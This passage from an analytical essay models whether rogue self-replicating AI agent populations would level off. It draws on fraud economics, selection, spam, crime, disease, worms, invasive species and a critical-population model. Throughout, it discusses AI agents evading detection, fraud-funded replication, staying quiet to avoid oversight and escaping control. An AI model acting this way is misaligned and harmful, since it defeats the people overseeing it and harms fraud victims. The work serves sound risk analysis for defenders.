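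Alvin Ånestrand's scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, published in May 2025, combines most of these ideas. An open release in mid-2026 leads to a first wave of rogue AIs, which grows to about 100,000 by November 2026 and a million in early 2027, still short of "saturation". When a stronger model leaks, it quickly replaces most of the existing population. The dates look too early, since no self-sustaining population had come to public attention by the end of October 2026. The scenario also requires a lot of money. Under the break-even formula, at $10,000 a year per unit, 100,000 units would need $1 billion a year and a million would need $10 billion, more than three times the reported losses to business email compromise. Some of the scenario's agents start with money from states or other backers, but a population of that size would need either very cheap computing or a lot of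 stolen hardware.

### Rivalry among rogue populations

Rogue agents might belong to several separate populations with different models, goals and bank balances. Competition between these populations can limit the size of each one without limiting the total number of rogue agents. If ten equal populations shared the $200 million niche, competition from the others would stop each one at about 2,000 units, but the total would still be 20,000.

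The total could also rise. A population that is outcompeted in one niche has a reason to look for another. If the ten populations spread over three niches of the same size, there would be room for 60,000 units. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* similarly predicts that agents that earn more than they spend will copy themselves, compete and spread into every economic niche.

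Fighting, by contrast, would lower the number. If each unit had to spend $2,500 a year protecting its money and machines from other rogue agents, the same niche would support 16,000 units instead of 20,000. Units that stole from each other would not add to total income and might raise the loss rate. But rivalry would keep the overall number low only if the agents spent most of their income on fighting. Cutting the population from 20,000 units to 2,000 would require each survivor to spend $90,000 a year on fighting, nine times its running costs.

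### Which agents would competition favour?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that it may favour AIs that pursue their own interests with little regard for people. The argument doesn't require an agent to want to survive. Agents with traits that help them persist become more common if their copies inherit those traits.

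The break-even formula shows which differences between agents would matter. In a full niche, each unit earns just enough for the usual kind of agent to replace itself. A variant that can replace itself on less income has money left over for extra copies. As the variant multiplies, income per unit falls below what the others need, and they die out. The table compares four variants in the $200 million niche.

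| Variant | Running cost per year | Lost per week | Set-up cost | Income each unit needs per year | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $10,000 | 20% | $2,500 | $36,000 | 5,600 |
| Cheaper to run | $5,000 | 20% | $2,500 | $31,000 | 6,500 |
| Harder to detect | $10,000 | 10% | $2,500 | $23,000 | 8,700 |
| Cheaper to copy | $10,000 | 20% | $100 | $11,040 | 18,100 |

Each variant would displace those that cost more to run, and the population would grow each time. Competition therefore leaves each unit with little money but tends to increase the number of units that a given income supports. When turnover is this high, cheap copying matters most, followed by avoiding detection and then cheap computing.

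Speed matters most while a niche is empty. The variant that copies itself fastest will fill most of the space, even if one that is cheaper to run displaces it later. Fast copying also favours spreading resources thinly. An agent with $10,000 could fund one copy for a year or 100 copies for about three and a half days each. If even two of the hundred found a steady income before their money ran out, the second strategy would produce more surviving agents.

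The biologist Thomas Ray observed this kind of selection in Tierra, an artificial world inside a computer. His *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors, while competing for processor time and memory. A routine called the "reaper" removed programs to make room for new ones. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the first program had 80 instructions, while its smallest descendant had 22 and could reproduce almost six times as fast.

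Parasites appeared early on. Ray (1996) reports in *parasites* that some programs shed almost half their code and ran the missing part from a neighbour's memory. With less to copy, they multiplied almost twice as fast as their hosts. A rogue agent could similarly rely on another agent's tools or steal from its wallet. Such agents would limit the populations they exploited but couldn't replace them entirely, because they would need hosts to survive.

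Memory was fixed in Tierra, Ray's simulation of self-copying programs, and selection favored smaller programs. About 3.6 programs of 22 instructions fit in the space of one with 80. Tierra's programs had no way to obtain more memory, so Ray's experiments are good evidence of how competition works under a fixed limit, but not of whether rogue agents would face one.

*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, describes the closest present-day counterpart to Tierra's small, fast programs: agents built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework. Each agent gets its individual character from about 50 kilobytes of text and rents access to an AI company's model for its intelligence. To copy itself, it only has to put the text on another server and start the framework there. The essay compares this with copying a model of 500 billion parameters, whose weights take up about a terabyte.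 Over a slow home connection, the text would take less than a second to upload and the weights about nine days.

These agents can also change easily. A copy may inherit any edits an agent has made to its own files, and files from different agents can be combined. *Personality Self-Replicators* concludes that the agents best at spreading would become more common, within the limits of the underlying model. But an agent that is easy to copy isn't necessarily inexpensive to run. It has to pay for every call to the model, or find someone else to pay, and the company that provides the model can cut it off. An agent that carries its own weights is slower to copy but doesn't depend on a provider. Competition might therefore favour agents that use a provider's model at first, and agents that carry their own weights after AI companies began blocking the others.

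It is uncertain how much selection would matter in practice. In a 2026 model, EleutherAI treats Hendrycks's claim as an open question, and the model's central estimate gives neither cooperative nor uncooperative AI an advantage in propagating itself. Copies of a single open-weight model would also start out nearly identical, so selection could at first act only on differences in their notes, tools and instructions. Developers release much better models every few months, and a rogue population might change more by adopting those than through many generations of small edits.

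### Would rivals hold back or escalate?

A population that depends on fraud has some reason to limit it, because too much fraud leads banks to tighten their checks and makes customers more suspicious. Whether it would hold back depends on who bears the cost of that response. Suppose a more aggressive scam would earn a population an extra $1 million a year but lead banks to take measures that cost rogue agents $3 million a year in total. A population with no rivals would bear the whole cost and lose $2 million a year overall, so it would do better not to run the scam.

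With ten equal populations, one that runs the scam gains $1 million and bears only a tenth of the cost, $300,000. Each therefore comes out ahead by escalating, whatever the others do. If all ten escalate, each gains $1 million but loses $3 million. The niche's income falls from $200 million to $180 million, and the number of units falls from 20,000 to 18,000. Competition has reduced the population by a tenth, but the remaining agents are more aggressive, and banks and their customers have to live with the extra checks.

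The result is different if the cost falls on whoever caused it. A population that lost the full $3 million itself would have no reason to run the scam, however many rivals it had. Defenders would need to tell the populations apart, which would be difficult if the agents all used the same open-weight model and changed accounts often. Ball proposes persistent identifiers for AI agents, so that authorities could freeze the assets of agents that commit crimes while lawful ones carried on trading. That would give individual agents a reason to obey the law, provided criminal ones couldn't get new identities.

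Agents in one coordinated group could also hold back together. Copies that shared a goal and money would have no reason to undercut or cause trouble for one another, and they could divide up niches instead of competing for them. But that would also remove much of the competition expected to limit their numbers.

Detection is a separate pressure towards quiet behaviour, because most of the harm from being caught falls on the unit that is caught. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, an agent that did no visible harm would look like any other web application that calls a language model, and few people would go looking for it. Each quiet agent would probably do less damage, but there could be more of them. In the table above, halving the share of units lost each week raises the break-even number from 5,600 to 8,700.

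## Do crime, spam and endemic disease show that a nuisance stays bounded?

Spam, crime and infectious disease have lasted for decades or longer without overwhelming society. People who expect rogue AI populations to level off can cite these cases as evidence that something usually stops a nuisance from growing. But the comparisons support them only if friction, rather than police, vaccination programmes or security teams, keeps spam, crime and disease steady. It also matters whether a nuisance becomes more capable as it multiplies.

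### Spam

Spam is probably the closest match to rogue agents that fund themselves by selling things. In the late 2000s, most spam came from botnets, which are networks of hacked computers that a controller runs remotely.

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured what a botnet earns from spam. They infiltrated one called Storm and changed the links in some of its pharmacy advertisements to lead to a harmless copy of the shop. Over 26 days Storm sent almost 350 million of these emails, and 28 people tried to buy something, or one per 12.5 million emails. Their purchases would have brought in about $8 per million emails sent.

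Hired spammers charged just under $80 per million messages, so a shop that paid this price would have spent about ten dollars for every dollar it took in. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners avoided the price by advertising the pills on their own behalf. Scaled up to the whole botnet, sales came to perhaps $3.5 million a year, of which the pharmacy would have kept about half. The other half would pay for 175 AI agents at the cost used earlier, $10,000 a year each. Other spam campaigns may have done much better or worse, and Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their sales rate elsewhere.

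Defenders had a lot to do with the thin margins, even though these look like friction. Of about 41,000 Storm machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% were on a widely used blacklist of spam senders. Half of those added only after receiving their orders were added within 90 minutes. A filter that scans all incoming email counts as friction, like routine patching, while a blacklist that cuts off particular machines is active suppression. Many mail providers use both, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

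On 11 November 2008, two internet companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose servers controlled several major botnets. This came close to an experiment on whether spam has a stable level. In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton (2009) confirmed a sharp drop in spam at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Estimates of the worldwide fall ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which tracks spammers, saw a fall of about 60% and thought the low estimates probably came from places that counted spam only after blocklists had removed much of it. When McColo briefly found another connection, its bots started sending again.

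Spam began to rise again after two weeks and was back at its old volume within four months, according to Martin (2009), *Spam levels recover*. A population at a stable equilibrium would recover in the same way after losing more than half its members. The comparison isn't exact, because the shutdown cut the bots off from their controllers but left the computers infected, so the spammers didn't have to rebuild from nothing. They also seem to have learned from the shutdown, as Google's researchers saw signs that spammers were building sturdier botnets or running them below capacity to avoid attention.

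Targeting spammers' payments did more lasting damage. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam in 2010, bought goods from the advertised shops and traced the payments. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. Spammers could buy a new web address for under a dollar and a thousand hacked computers for $5 to $200, but a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange.

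Brand owners and card companies then began closing those accounts. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes over two years and found that a focused campaign had severely reduced credit-card sales of counterfeit software. Less careful campaigns against online pharmacies had weaker effects, though some programmes closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment. This active suppression worked because it removed something the sellers couldn't quickly replace. The same approach would be harder against rogue agents, because cryptocurrency might let them do without a bank. Cutting off access to the chips that run capable models might work better, at least against agents that rent those chips.

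Spam now seems to be a bounded nuisance, holding fairly steady at nearly half of all email. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* puts it at 44.99% of email sent worldwide, down 2.28 percentage points from 2024. The yearly share reached roughly 85% in 2009 but has stayed between about 45% and 49% since 2021. Filters catch most spam before people see it.

Spammers have improved their methods over the years. Blacklists pushed them to build botnets, and content filters pushed them to vary the wording of each message and send more messages. But infecting more computers did not make the Storm botnet more sophisticated. Kanich and colleagues guessed that developing and maintaining it took two or three good programmers. The infected computers contributed only their internet connections.

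### Crime

The standard economic model of crime treats its level as partly a choice. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, assumed that offenders weigh what they could gain against the risk of punishment. In a simple version, a crime that gains G dollars, with a chance p of a punishment equivalent to losing F dollars, is worth committing if

G > pF

If a theft is worth $1,000 and the thief would pay $5,000 to avoid the punishment, a 10% chance of punishment leaves the thief $500 ahead on average. The thief breaks even at 20% and loses an average of $250 at 25%. People differ in what they could steal and how much they fear prison, so raising the chance of punishment reduces crime gradually instead of ending it at one threshold.

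The public sets p through its spending on police and courts. Because catching offenders costs money, eliminating crime would cost more than it was worth. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that the model's optimal amount of crime is therefore above zero. Under the model, a government should add police until the last dollar spent prevents only a dollar's worth of harm. If real governments behaved roughly like this, a steady crime rate would partly reflect how much suppression they were willing to buy.

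The effect of police on crime is hard to measure because cities send more police to places with more crime. After terrorists bombed a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted police around the clock outside Jewish institutions. Because the reasons for this were unrelated to car theft, Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) could measure the effect of the police by comparing car thefts in three neighbourhoods before and after. Thefts on the protected blocks fell by about 75% relative to blocks without such institutions, but the police had no appreciable effect outside the narrow area they were guarding.

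Later work casts some doubt on what this meant for the city as a whole. Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, point out that the government moved police away from unprotected blocks, so the comparison blocks may have lost some protection. A seminar draft by Di Tella and Schargrodsky had also found that thefts rose nearby by about as much as they fell on the guarded blocks, leaving no overall effect. Rogue agents could move in the same way. If one cloud company checked its customers carefully and its competitors did not, the agents might rent from the competitors.

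A more drastic test came on 7 October 1969, when Montreal's police went on strike for about sixteen hours. Robbers held up six banks, and crowds looted around a hundred shops. The city was already tense, and the strike was too short to show where crime would have settled, but it suggests that ordinary life in Montreal depended on policing more than it had appeared to.

Friction also does a lot to limit crime. Shops have locks, burglary takes effort, and most people don't want to rob anyone. That last limit may not apply as well to AI agents. A single agent willing to commit fraud could be copied, or copy itself, as often as the available computers allowed, whereas an unscrupulous person can't produce a thousand identical adults in a week. Even if nearly all escaped agents were harmless at first, the few that weren't could come to make up most of the population.

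Crime rates are less steady than the comparison suggests. The US property crime rate fell by well over half between 1991 and 2024, while online crime grew. Victims reported almost $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). That is five times the $4.2 billion reported in 2020, an average increase of 38% a year.

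The number of complaints grew much more slowly than the losses. The FBI received about 790,000 complaints in 2020 and a little over a million in 2025, while the average reported loss rose from about $5,300 to about $20,000. A graph of complaints alone would look almost like a population approaching its limit, even though losses kept climbing. Similarly, the number of rogue agents could level off while the harm they cause keeps growing, if each agent becomes more capable.

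One kind of fraud can also level off while the total grows. Reported losses to business email compromise went from $2.9 billion in 2023 to about $3.05 billion in 2025, while losses to investment fraud rose from about $4.6 billion to $8.65 billion. Either email compromise had reached its limit or defenders had learned to protect against it, and criminals found more room in investment fraud.

These figures include only what victims report, so they miss a lot. More than 3,600 people and organisations complained of ransomware in 2025 but reported only $32.3 million in losses, about six times the average ransom payment Rohlf gave for 2024. Better reporting could also explain some of the growth, but it would have to explain most of the fivefold rise in losses before online crime could count as a nuisance that stays bounded.

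AI doesn't yet account for much of the total. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025, and HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 22,364 of them, with nearly $893 million in losses. That is about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses, although victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. Most of the growth so far has come from human criminals, who have become more productive by specialising and selling tools and services to one another.

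### Endemic disease

Before the vaccine arrived in 1963, measles infected an estimated 3 to 4 million Americans a year, close to the number of births, and almost every child caught it. Without deliberate suppression, the disease had a stable long-run level, but that level was about as high as it could be. Friction alone kept it stable, because people who recover from measles are immune for life and the virus could keep spreading only as new children were born.

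Vaccination changes this level in a way that is easy to calculate. Let R be the number of people one case would infect if nobody were immune, and let v be the share of babies who get a vaccine that always works. In the simplest model, with equal numbers of births and deaths, the number of infections settles at

infections per year = births × (1 − v − 1/R)

The term 1 − v is the share of babies who are unvaccinated and so can become new hosts for the virus. The last term, 1/R, is the share of people who never catch measles or get vaccinated. If the formula gives zero or less, the disease dies out.

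Measles has an R of about 15. In a country with 700,000 births a year, the formula gives about 653,000 infections a year with no vaccination, 93,000 when 80% of babies are vaccinated, 23,000 when 90% are, and none above 93.3%. Keeping measles away requires continued vaccination because another 700,000 babies without immunity are born each year.

Measles spread again in England after vaccination declined. Coverage among two-year-olds fell to about 80% by 2003–04, after a discredited 1998 paper linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to more than 1,300 in 2008, when health officials declared the disease endemic in the United Kingdom again. The increase was far smaller than the formula's long-run figure because most older people were still immune and the number of unprotected children grows only year by year.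 Canada eliminated measles in 1998 but lost its elimination status in November 2025, after an outbreak that lasted more than a year.

Vaccination is closer to active suppression than to patching, even though it doesn't attack the virus directly. People vaccinate against measles specifically to deprive it of hosts, and the disease returns when they stop. Companies, by contrast, patch their software whether or not rogue agents exist. If they patched only because of rogue agents, they might stop once the agents became rare.

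Measles is also unusually poor at adapting to countermeasures. It has never evolved to evade the vaccine, which still uses descendants of a virus that doctors collected from a patient in 1954. Gonorrhoea, the infection used earlier to introduce the SIS model, has developed resistance to one class of antibiotic after another, including penicillin and the drugs that replaced it. More infections give bacteria more chances to produce a resistant strain, so in a weak sense they become more capable as their numbers grow. But resistance arises by chance, over years, and each new drug has so far worked for some time.

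### Old computer viruses

Computer viruses seem at first to support the bounded view better. In 1993, IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White published a study of virus incidents across a large, stable group of business computers. They found that only a small fraction of known viruses had ever caused a real incident, and that those in circulation infected surprisingly few machines. Viruses spread mainly through swapped disks, and most people swapped disks with only a few colleagues, so infections grew more slowly than exponentially.

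Kephart and White attribute the low, persistent level of viruses in well-run companies partly to friction and partly to staff searching for viruses and removing them. When staff found a virus on one machine, they also checked the machines that had exchanged software with it, a response Kephart and White called a "kill signal".

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, persisted after the search had mostly ended. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier for the flaw it exploited, but the worm still infected millions of Windows computers. Security companies and internet registries formed a working group that seized the web addresses Conficker used to fetch instructions, so its makers could no longer control it and abandoned it. Six years later, Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found nearly a million machines still infected.

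Conficker was slowly declining during those years, so it is better evidence of how long a population can last than of a steady level. The clean-up was even slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP, and national anti-botnet centres had made no visible difference. Owners of infected computers had little reason to remove the worm because it no longer did much that they would notice. A quiet rogue agent might last on neglected machines for the same reason.

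But Conficker couldn't learn new ways to spread, and without new instructions it could use only the few methods its makers had written into it. The worm that Guan and colleagues built devises its own attacks, so it isn't limited in this way. Two decades of experience with malware that used fixed methods are therefore a poor guide to how quickly patching would shrink a population of such worms.

### Invasive species

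People who expect rogue agents to spread widely compare them to a new species entering an ecosystem. Dean Ball makes this comparison in Hyperdimensional when discussing the arrival of AI agents that pay for themselves. Perrigo (2026) made it in TIME, in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Ball thinks the new agents need not be harmful, since some species, such as trees, benefit others simply by living. Ball thinks laws and institutions will determine how many agents behave like trees rather than parasites.

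According to a rule of thumb from the ecologist Mark Williamson, only about one in ten species introduced to the wild establishes a lasting population, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. The rule is rough, and some groups do much better. Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer found in 2005 that about half of the vertebrate species moved between Europe and North America established themselves, and about half of those spread widely.

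As with repeated escapes, a low success rate is less reassuring when there are many attempts. Ecologists find that how many individuals people release, and how often, is among the best predictors of whether a species takes hold. Ball reports meeting people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of self-supporting agents.

Some species also spread only after a long delay. Ingo Kowarik examined 184 foreign trees and shrubs that had spread in and around Brandenburg in Germany, and found an average delay of 147 years between introduction and first spread. A delay can be the slow early part of exponential growth, but it can also last until conditions change, such as when the climate warms or a pollinator arrives. For rogue agents, the change might be the release of a better open-weight model. A few hundred agents that barely replaced their losses could go unnoticed for a year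 and then start multiplying within days of the release.

By then it may be too late to remove them. In 2002, Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn reviewed attempts to eradicate weeds in California. Professional teams usually succeeded when the weed covered less than a hectare. They eradicated about a third of infestations between 1 and 100 hectares and a quarter of those between 100 and 1,000, and were unlikely to eradicate anything larger.

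Invading species can also evolve to spread faster as they advance. Farmers' advisers brought cane toads to Australia in 1935 to eat beetles. The toads at first advanced about 10 kilometres a year, but by the early 2000s they were covering more than 50. The fastest toads reach new territory first and breed with each other, and toads at the front have evolved longer legs. Of all these comparisons, this comes closest to a population that grows faster because it has grown, though the acceleration took about 70 years.

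But even successful invasive species eventually stop increasing. A New Yorker released about a hundred starlings in 1890 and 1891, and the birds spread across North America. Their population may have reached 200 million before falling to less than half that number. They ran out of suitable places to live, as the logistic equation would predict. Friction can therefore limit a population and still let it become enormous, and people may then have no practical way of removing it.

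### How much of each level is suppression?

| Comparison | Main limits | Friction or suppression? | More capable with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Few buyers, filters, blacklists, banks | Both, probably more suppression | Slightly, through its programmers |
| Ordinary crime | Scruples, locks, risk of arrest | Both, in unknown proportions | Slightly |
| Online crime | No steady level in reported losses | Both, but not enough to stop growth | Yes, through specialisation |
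| Measles | Supply of people without immunity | Friction before 1963, mostly vaccination since | No |
| Conficker | Vulnerable machines, loss of its controllers | Both, followed by slow decline | No |
| Invasive species | Habitat, food, predators | Mostly friction | Sometimes, over generations |

Suppression explains nearly all of the fall in measles since 1960. It probably also explains much of why well-run companies have few computer viruses and why spam hasn't made people give up email. It is much harder to judge how much suppression and friction each limit ordinary crime, because no country has gone without police for long enough to find out. Where friction has acted alone, as with starlings and with measles before the vaccine, growth has stopped only near the limit set by the number of available hosts or the size of the habitat.

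These cases therefore only partly support the bounded view. They make it plausible that the number of rogue agents would level off somewhere, but give little reason to expect that the level would be tolerable if nobody worked to lower it.

Some practical lessons from these cases should also apply to agents that can learn. A one-off shutdown like McColo's suppresses a population for a few months, while removing something it is slow to replace can do it lasting damage. A population is also far easier to remove while it is small. But defenders in these cases had time to respond, because their opponents improved through accidental mutations or the work of a few people. A rogue agent that discovered a new way into a server could send the method to every other agent the same day. The Storm botnet had hundreds of thousands of computers at its height and perhaps three programmers, whereas every agent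 in a population of 10,000 capable agents could be a programmer, although many would probably duplicate each other's work.

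## What happens if agents become more capable as their numbers grow?

If thousands of rogue agents could work together on the same break-in, a large population might succeed where a small one fails. Crawley and Tanaka built their model to explore this possibility. Each agent's capability stays fixed (self-improvement is a separate mechanism), and only the number of agents working together changes. In the model, this change alone can turn a shrinking population into a growing one.

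### Separate and joint attempts

For agents that work alone, growth depends on the three quantities introduced earlier: the chance q that an attempt succeeds, the κ units that a success adds, and the fraction μ of units lost during an attempt. If each attempt takes a period of length τ, numbers change according to

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The break-even success rate, μ/κ, is the same for ten units as for ten million. The examples below use κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, so units working alone must succeed more than one time in five for their population to grow.

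In the collaborative version, all N units work on one shared attempt per period. They divide up the search for a way in and tell each other what they find. The chance of success, p(N), now depends on how many units there are. A success lets every unit add κ others, or κN in total, so

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The break-even success rate is still μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. But a population can now reach it by getting bigger.

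To work out how quickly p(N) rises, they treat an attempt as a search through branching possibilities. The agents have to find an opening, gain access, obtain a model and a machine, set everything up and check that it runs. Each step offers several options, and most lead nowhere. Searching one step deeper takes B times as much work, where B is the typical number of options. Each extra step also resolves the same fraction of the cases that were still failing, at a rate ρ. If N units do N times the useful work of one, the success rate is

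p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here N_ref is the size of a tested group and p_ref is that group's success rate. The exponent β, which equals ρ/ln B, is the "collaboration gain". Doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). If β is 0.035, doubling a group that fails 90% of the time would lower its failure rate to about 87.8%.

### The critical population

Setting p(N) equal to p_crit and solving for N gives the critical population:

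N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

The fraction in square brackets is the factor by which the chance of failure must fall. Raising it to the power 1/β gives how many times larger the group must be. The formula requires κ to be greater than μ, since otherwise even guaranteed success would not make up for the losses.

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests a group of 16 agents, which succeeds 10% of the time but needs a 20% success rate to break even. Its failure rate must therefore fall from 90% to 80%, a factor of 1.125. With β at 0.035, that requires a group about 29 times as large, or 463 agents.

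| Units | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Average change per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −10.0% |
| 128 | 16.3% | −3.7% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +2.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 38.9% | +18.9% |

The laboratory would see its population of 16 agents shrink and might conclude that the model was safe, even though a population of 500 copies of the same model could grow. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to increase population sizes gradually and test as they go.

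Growth speeds up above the threshold, but its rate has a limit. Even a population that always succeeded would gain only 80% per attempt, which corresponds to an R of 5. Growth is very slow at first. Going from 500 units to 1,000 takes about 83 attempts, while going from 10,000 to 20,000 takes about 8. If each attempt took a week, the first doubling would take 19 months, and the population could easily look steady for much of that time.

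The threshold is extremely sensitive to the success and loss rates because the term in brackets is raised to the power 1/β, which is about 29. If the group of 16 succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold would fall from 463 to about 90. If the loss rate rose from 20% to 30%, the threshold would rise to about 21,000. Crawley and Tanaka chose the 10% and 20% for illustration, so 463 is not an estimate for any real system.

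### Goldfish and the Allee effect

Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect, after the American ecologist Warder Allee. In 1932, Allee and Bowen reported that goldfish survive poison longer in groups. They put each group of ten fish, and each lone fish, into a litre of water containing colloidal silver. The grouped fish lived for an average of 507 minutes and the lone fish for 182. Allee explained in *The Social Life of Animals* (1938) that slime from the fish turned much of the silver into a less toxic form, and that ten fish could share a dose that would easily have killed any one of them.

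The protection largely or wholly disappeared when a group of ten fish faced ten times as much silver. Grouping had helped because the amount of silver stayed the same as the group grew. Crawley and Tanaka's agents benefit similarly because one successful break-in opens the way for all of them. If every new machine needed its own break-in, the work would grow with the population, and much of the advantage of numbers could disappear, as it did for the fish.

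The goldfish study measured survival, so it did not show a population threshold. Allee also describes an experiment with bacteria that came closer to showing one. Single cells of *Bacillus coli* did not grow on a plate containing gentian violet, a dye that poisons many bacteria. Steady growth began only when at least thirty cells were placed together.

*Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves* explains how ecologists distinguish component from demographic Allee effects. In a component effect, the presence of more animals improves one part of an individual's fitness, such as survival. In a demographic effect, the whole population grows faster as it gets larger. A component effect need not produce a demographic one, because crowding may harm the animals as much in other ways. A demographic effect may also be weak, in which case a small population still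 grows, but slowly. Only a strong demographic effect creates a size below which the population shrinks.

Strong Allee effects have proved hard to find in nature. A 2009 review, *The evidence for Allee effects*, found conclusive examples of Allee effects in 59 animal species but little evidence of a critical density for most populations. Gregory, Bradshaw and colleagues examined 1,198 natural populations and published the result in 2010 as *Limited evidence for the demographic Allee effect from numerous species across taxa*. *Allee effects in social species* (Angulo, Luque and colleagues, 2018) reports that robust evidence of a greater tendency towards Allee effects is rare even for social animals, which might be expected to depend most on company.

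This is partly because animals in sparse populations are hard to find and count. But the record is still a reason for caution about inferring "large populations of agents will grow" from "groups of agents do better on this task". Nearly all the evidence about groups of AI agents is of the component kind.

### What if pooling works less well?

So far, we have assumed that N units do N times the useful work of one. Crawley and Tanaka try other possibilities in their appendix, keeping the same 10% and 20% success rates and the same β.

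| Useful work done by the group | Sizes at which it grows | What happens to a large population |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to numbers | Above 463 | Growth speeds up |
| Rises more slowly, as N^0.72 | Above 1,714 | Growth speeds up |
| Levels off, mostly beyond 1,500 units | Above 550 | Growth continues at a constant rate |
| Peaks at 1,500 units, then falls | Between 761 and 2,610 | Settles at 2,610 |

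Useful work may grow more slowly than the number of agents because agents repeat each other's searches. If it grows as the number of agents to the power 0.72, a hundred agents do about 28 times the useful work of one. This nearly quadruples the threshold but doesn't change the overall conclusion. The adjustment applies only if β describes the benefit of extra work. A β measured directly from the success rates of groups of different sizes already includes the effect of duplicated effort, so applying the 0.72 as well would count it twice.

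Useful work could also level off if everything has to pass through one bottleneck, such as a coordinator that checks results. The success rate then has a maximum of about 23% in this example. Since that is above the break-even rate of 20%, a population past the threshold keeps growing by about 3% per attempt. A limit on what teamwork can achieve therefore doesn't by itself limit the population. But if β were below about 0.026, the maximum would be under 20% and a population of any size would shrink.

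The last row of the table shows that the same model can produce a steady population as well as runaway growth. If extra agents interfere with each other enough, the success rate rises and then falls as the population grows, crossing 20% twice. A population slightly above 2,610 units shrinks back to that size, and one slightly below grows back to it, so 2,610 is an endemic equilibrium.

This steady level differs from the one in the SIS model, where a few survivors are usually enough to rebuild the whole population. Here, a clean-up that removed half of the 2,610 units would have no lasting effect, but one that removed three-quarters would leave about 650, which is below the lower threshold of 761. The survivors would then tend to die out without further effort. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed* notes that Allee effects can help people eradicate pests in this way.

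The steady level is fragile, though. Crawley and Tanaka point out that it depends on agents being unable to avoid congestion. Capable agents would probably notice that their group had become too large. They could leave surplus members idle, so that the group's useful work would level off instead of falling. They could also split up, since a group of 3,000 would shrink but two groups of 1,500 would each grow.

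### What the threshold takes for granted

We can relax the assumption of unlimited targets by combining this model with the SIS model. Suppose there are 100,000 hosts and κ falls in proportion to the share already occupied. The population still needs teamwork to take off, and the threshold rises only slightly, from 463 to about 480. But a population that passes the threshold now stops growing at about 36,000, because the supply of hosts is limited.

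The assumption that a success adds κN units matters even more. It is reasonable if the agents discover a flaw in software that runs on many servers, because every agent can then exploit it, but much less reasonable if they steal one account or break into one company. Suppose a success added 100 units regardless of the group's size. Losses would still grow with the population, but gains could never exceed 100 per attempt, so the population would settle at about 73. Runaway growth therefore requires discoveries that yield more when more agents can exploit them.

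The loss rate might also rise with numbers, and it wouldn't have to rise much to stop growth. Between 1,000 and 10,000 units, the chance of success improves only from 22% to 28%. If the loss rate climbed from 20% to 30% over the same range, the population would settle at a stable level between those sizes.

Even if teamwork among AI agents turned out to be useless, a critical population could still exist because defenders can be overstretched. Suppose each unit adds 0.15 others a week without any teamwork, and defenders can remove a fifth of the units each week but never more than 1,000. A population below about 6,700 units shrinks, but above that size additions exceed 1,000 a week and the population grows. Animals show something similar, and *The evidence for Allee effects* reports that in vertebrates the effect most commonly comes from interactions between predators and prey.

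Another problem is that 463 units is the break-even size only on average, and a typical population of that size shrinks. With one joint attempt per period, a success increases the population by 80% after losses and a failure shrinks it by 20%. At 463 units, ten attempts would typically bring two successes and eight failures, leaving a little over half the population. The average stays level only because a few lucky populations grow enormously. A typical population would need about 7,800 units to break even, or about 615 if gains and losses were a tenth as large.

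Success depends on how many agents work together. A single group of 2,000 would succeed about 24% of the time and grow, while ten rival groups of 200 would each succeed less than 18% of the time and shrink. The competition between rogue populations discussed earlier could therefore keep all of them below the threshold, even though it might do little to limit their total number in a shared niche.

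### Do larger groups of agents actually do better?

Direct evidence about β is scarce. Crawley and Tanaka estimated it from OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested alone and in groups of 4 and 16, at five levels of reasoning effort. β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can write a working exploit for a known software flaw, and from 0.113 to 0.328 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches.

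Each estimate rests on three data points, and the single agent's score fixes where the curve starts, so only two points determine its shape. In the example with 16 agents, the range from SEC-Bench Pro alone would put the threshold anywhere from about 90 to about 1,800 units. Neither benchmark includes tasks in which agents add new units. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits as a consistency check and warn against extending them to larger populations.

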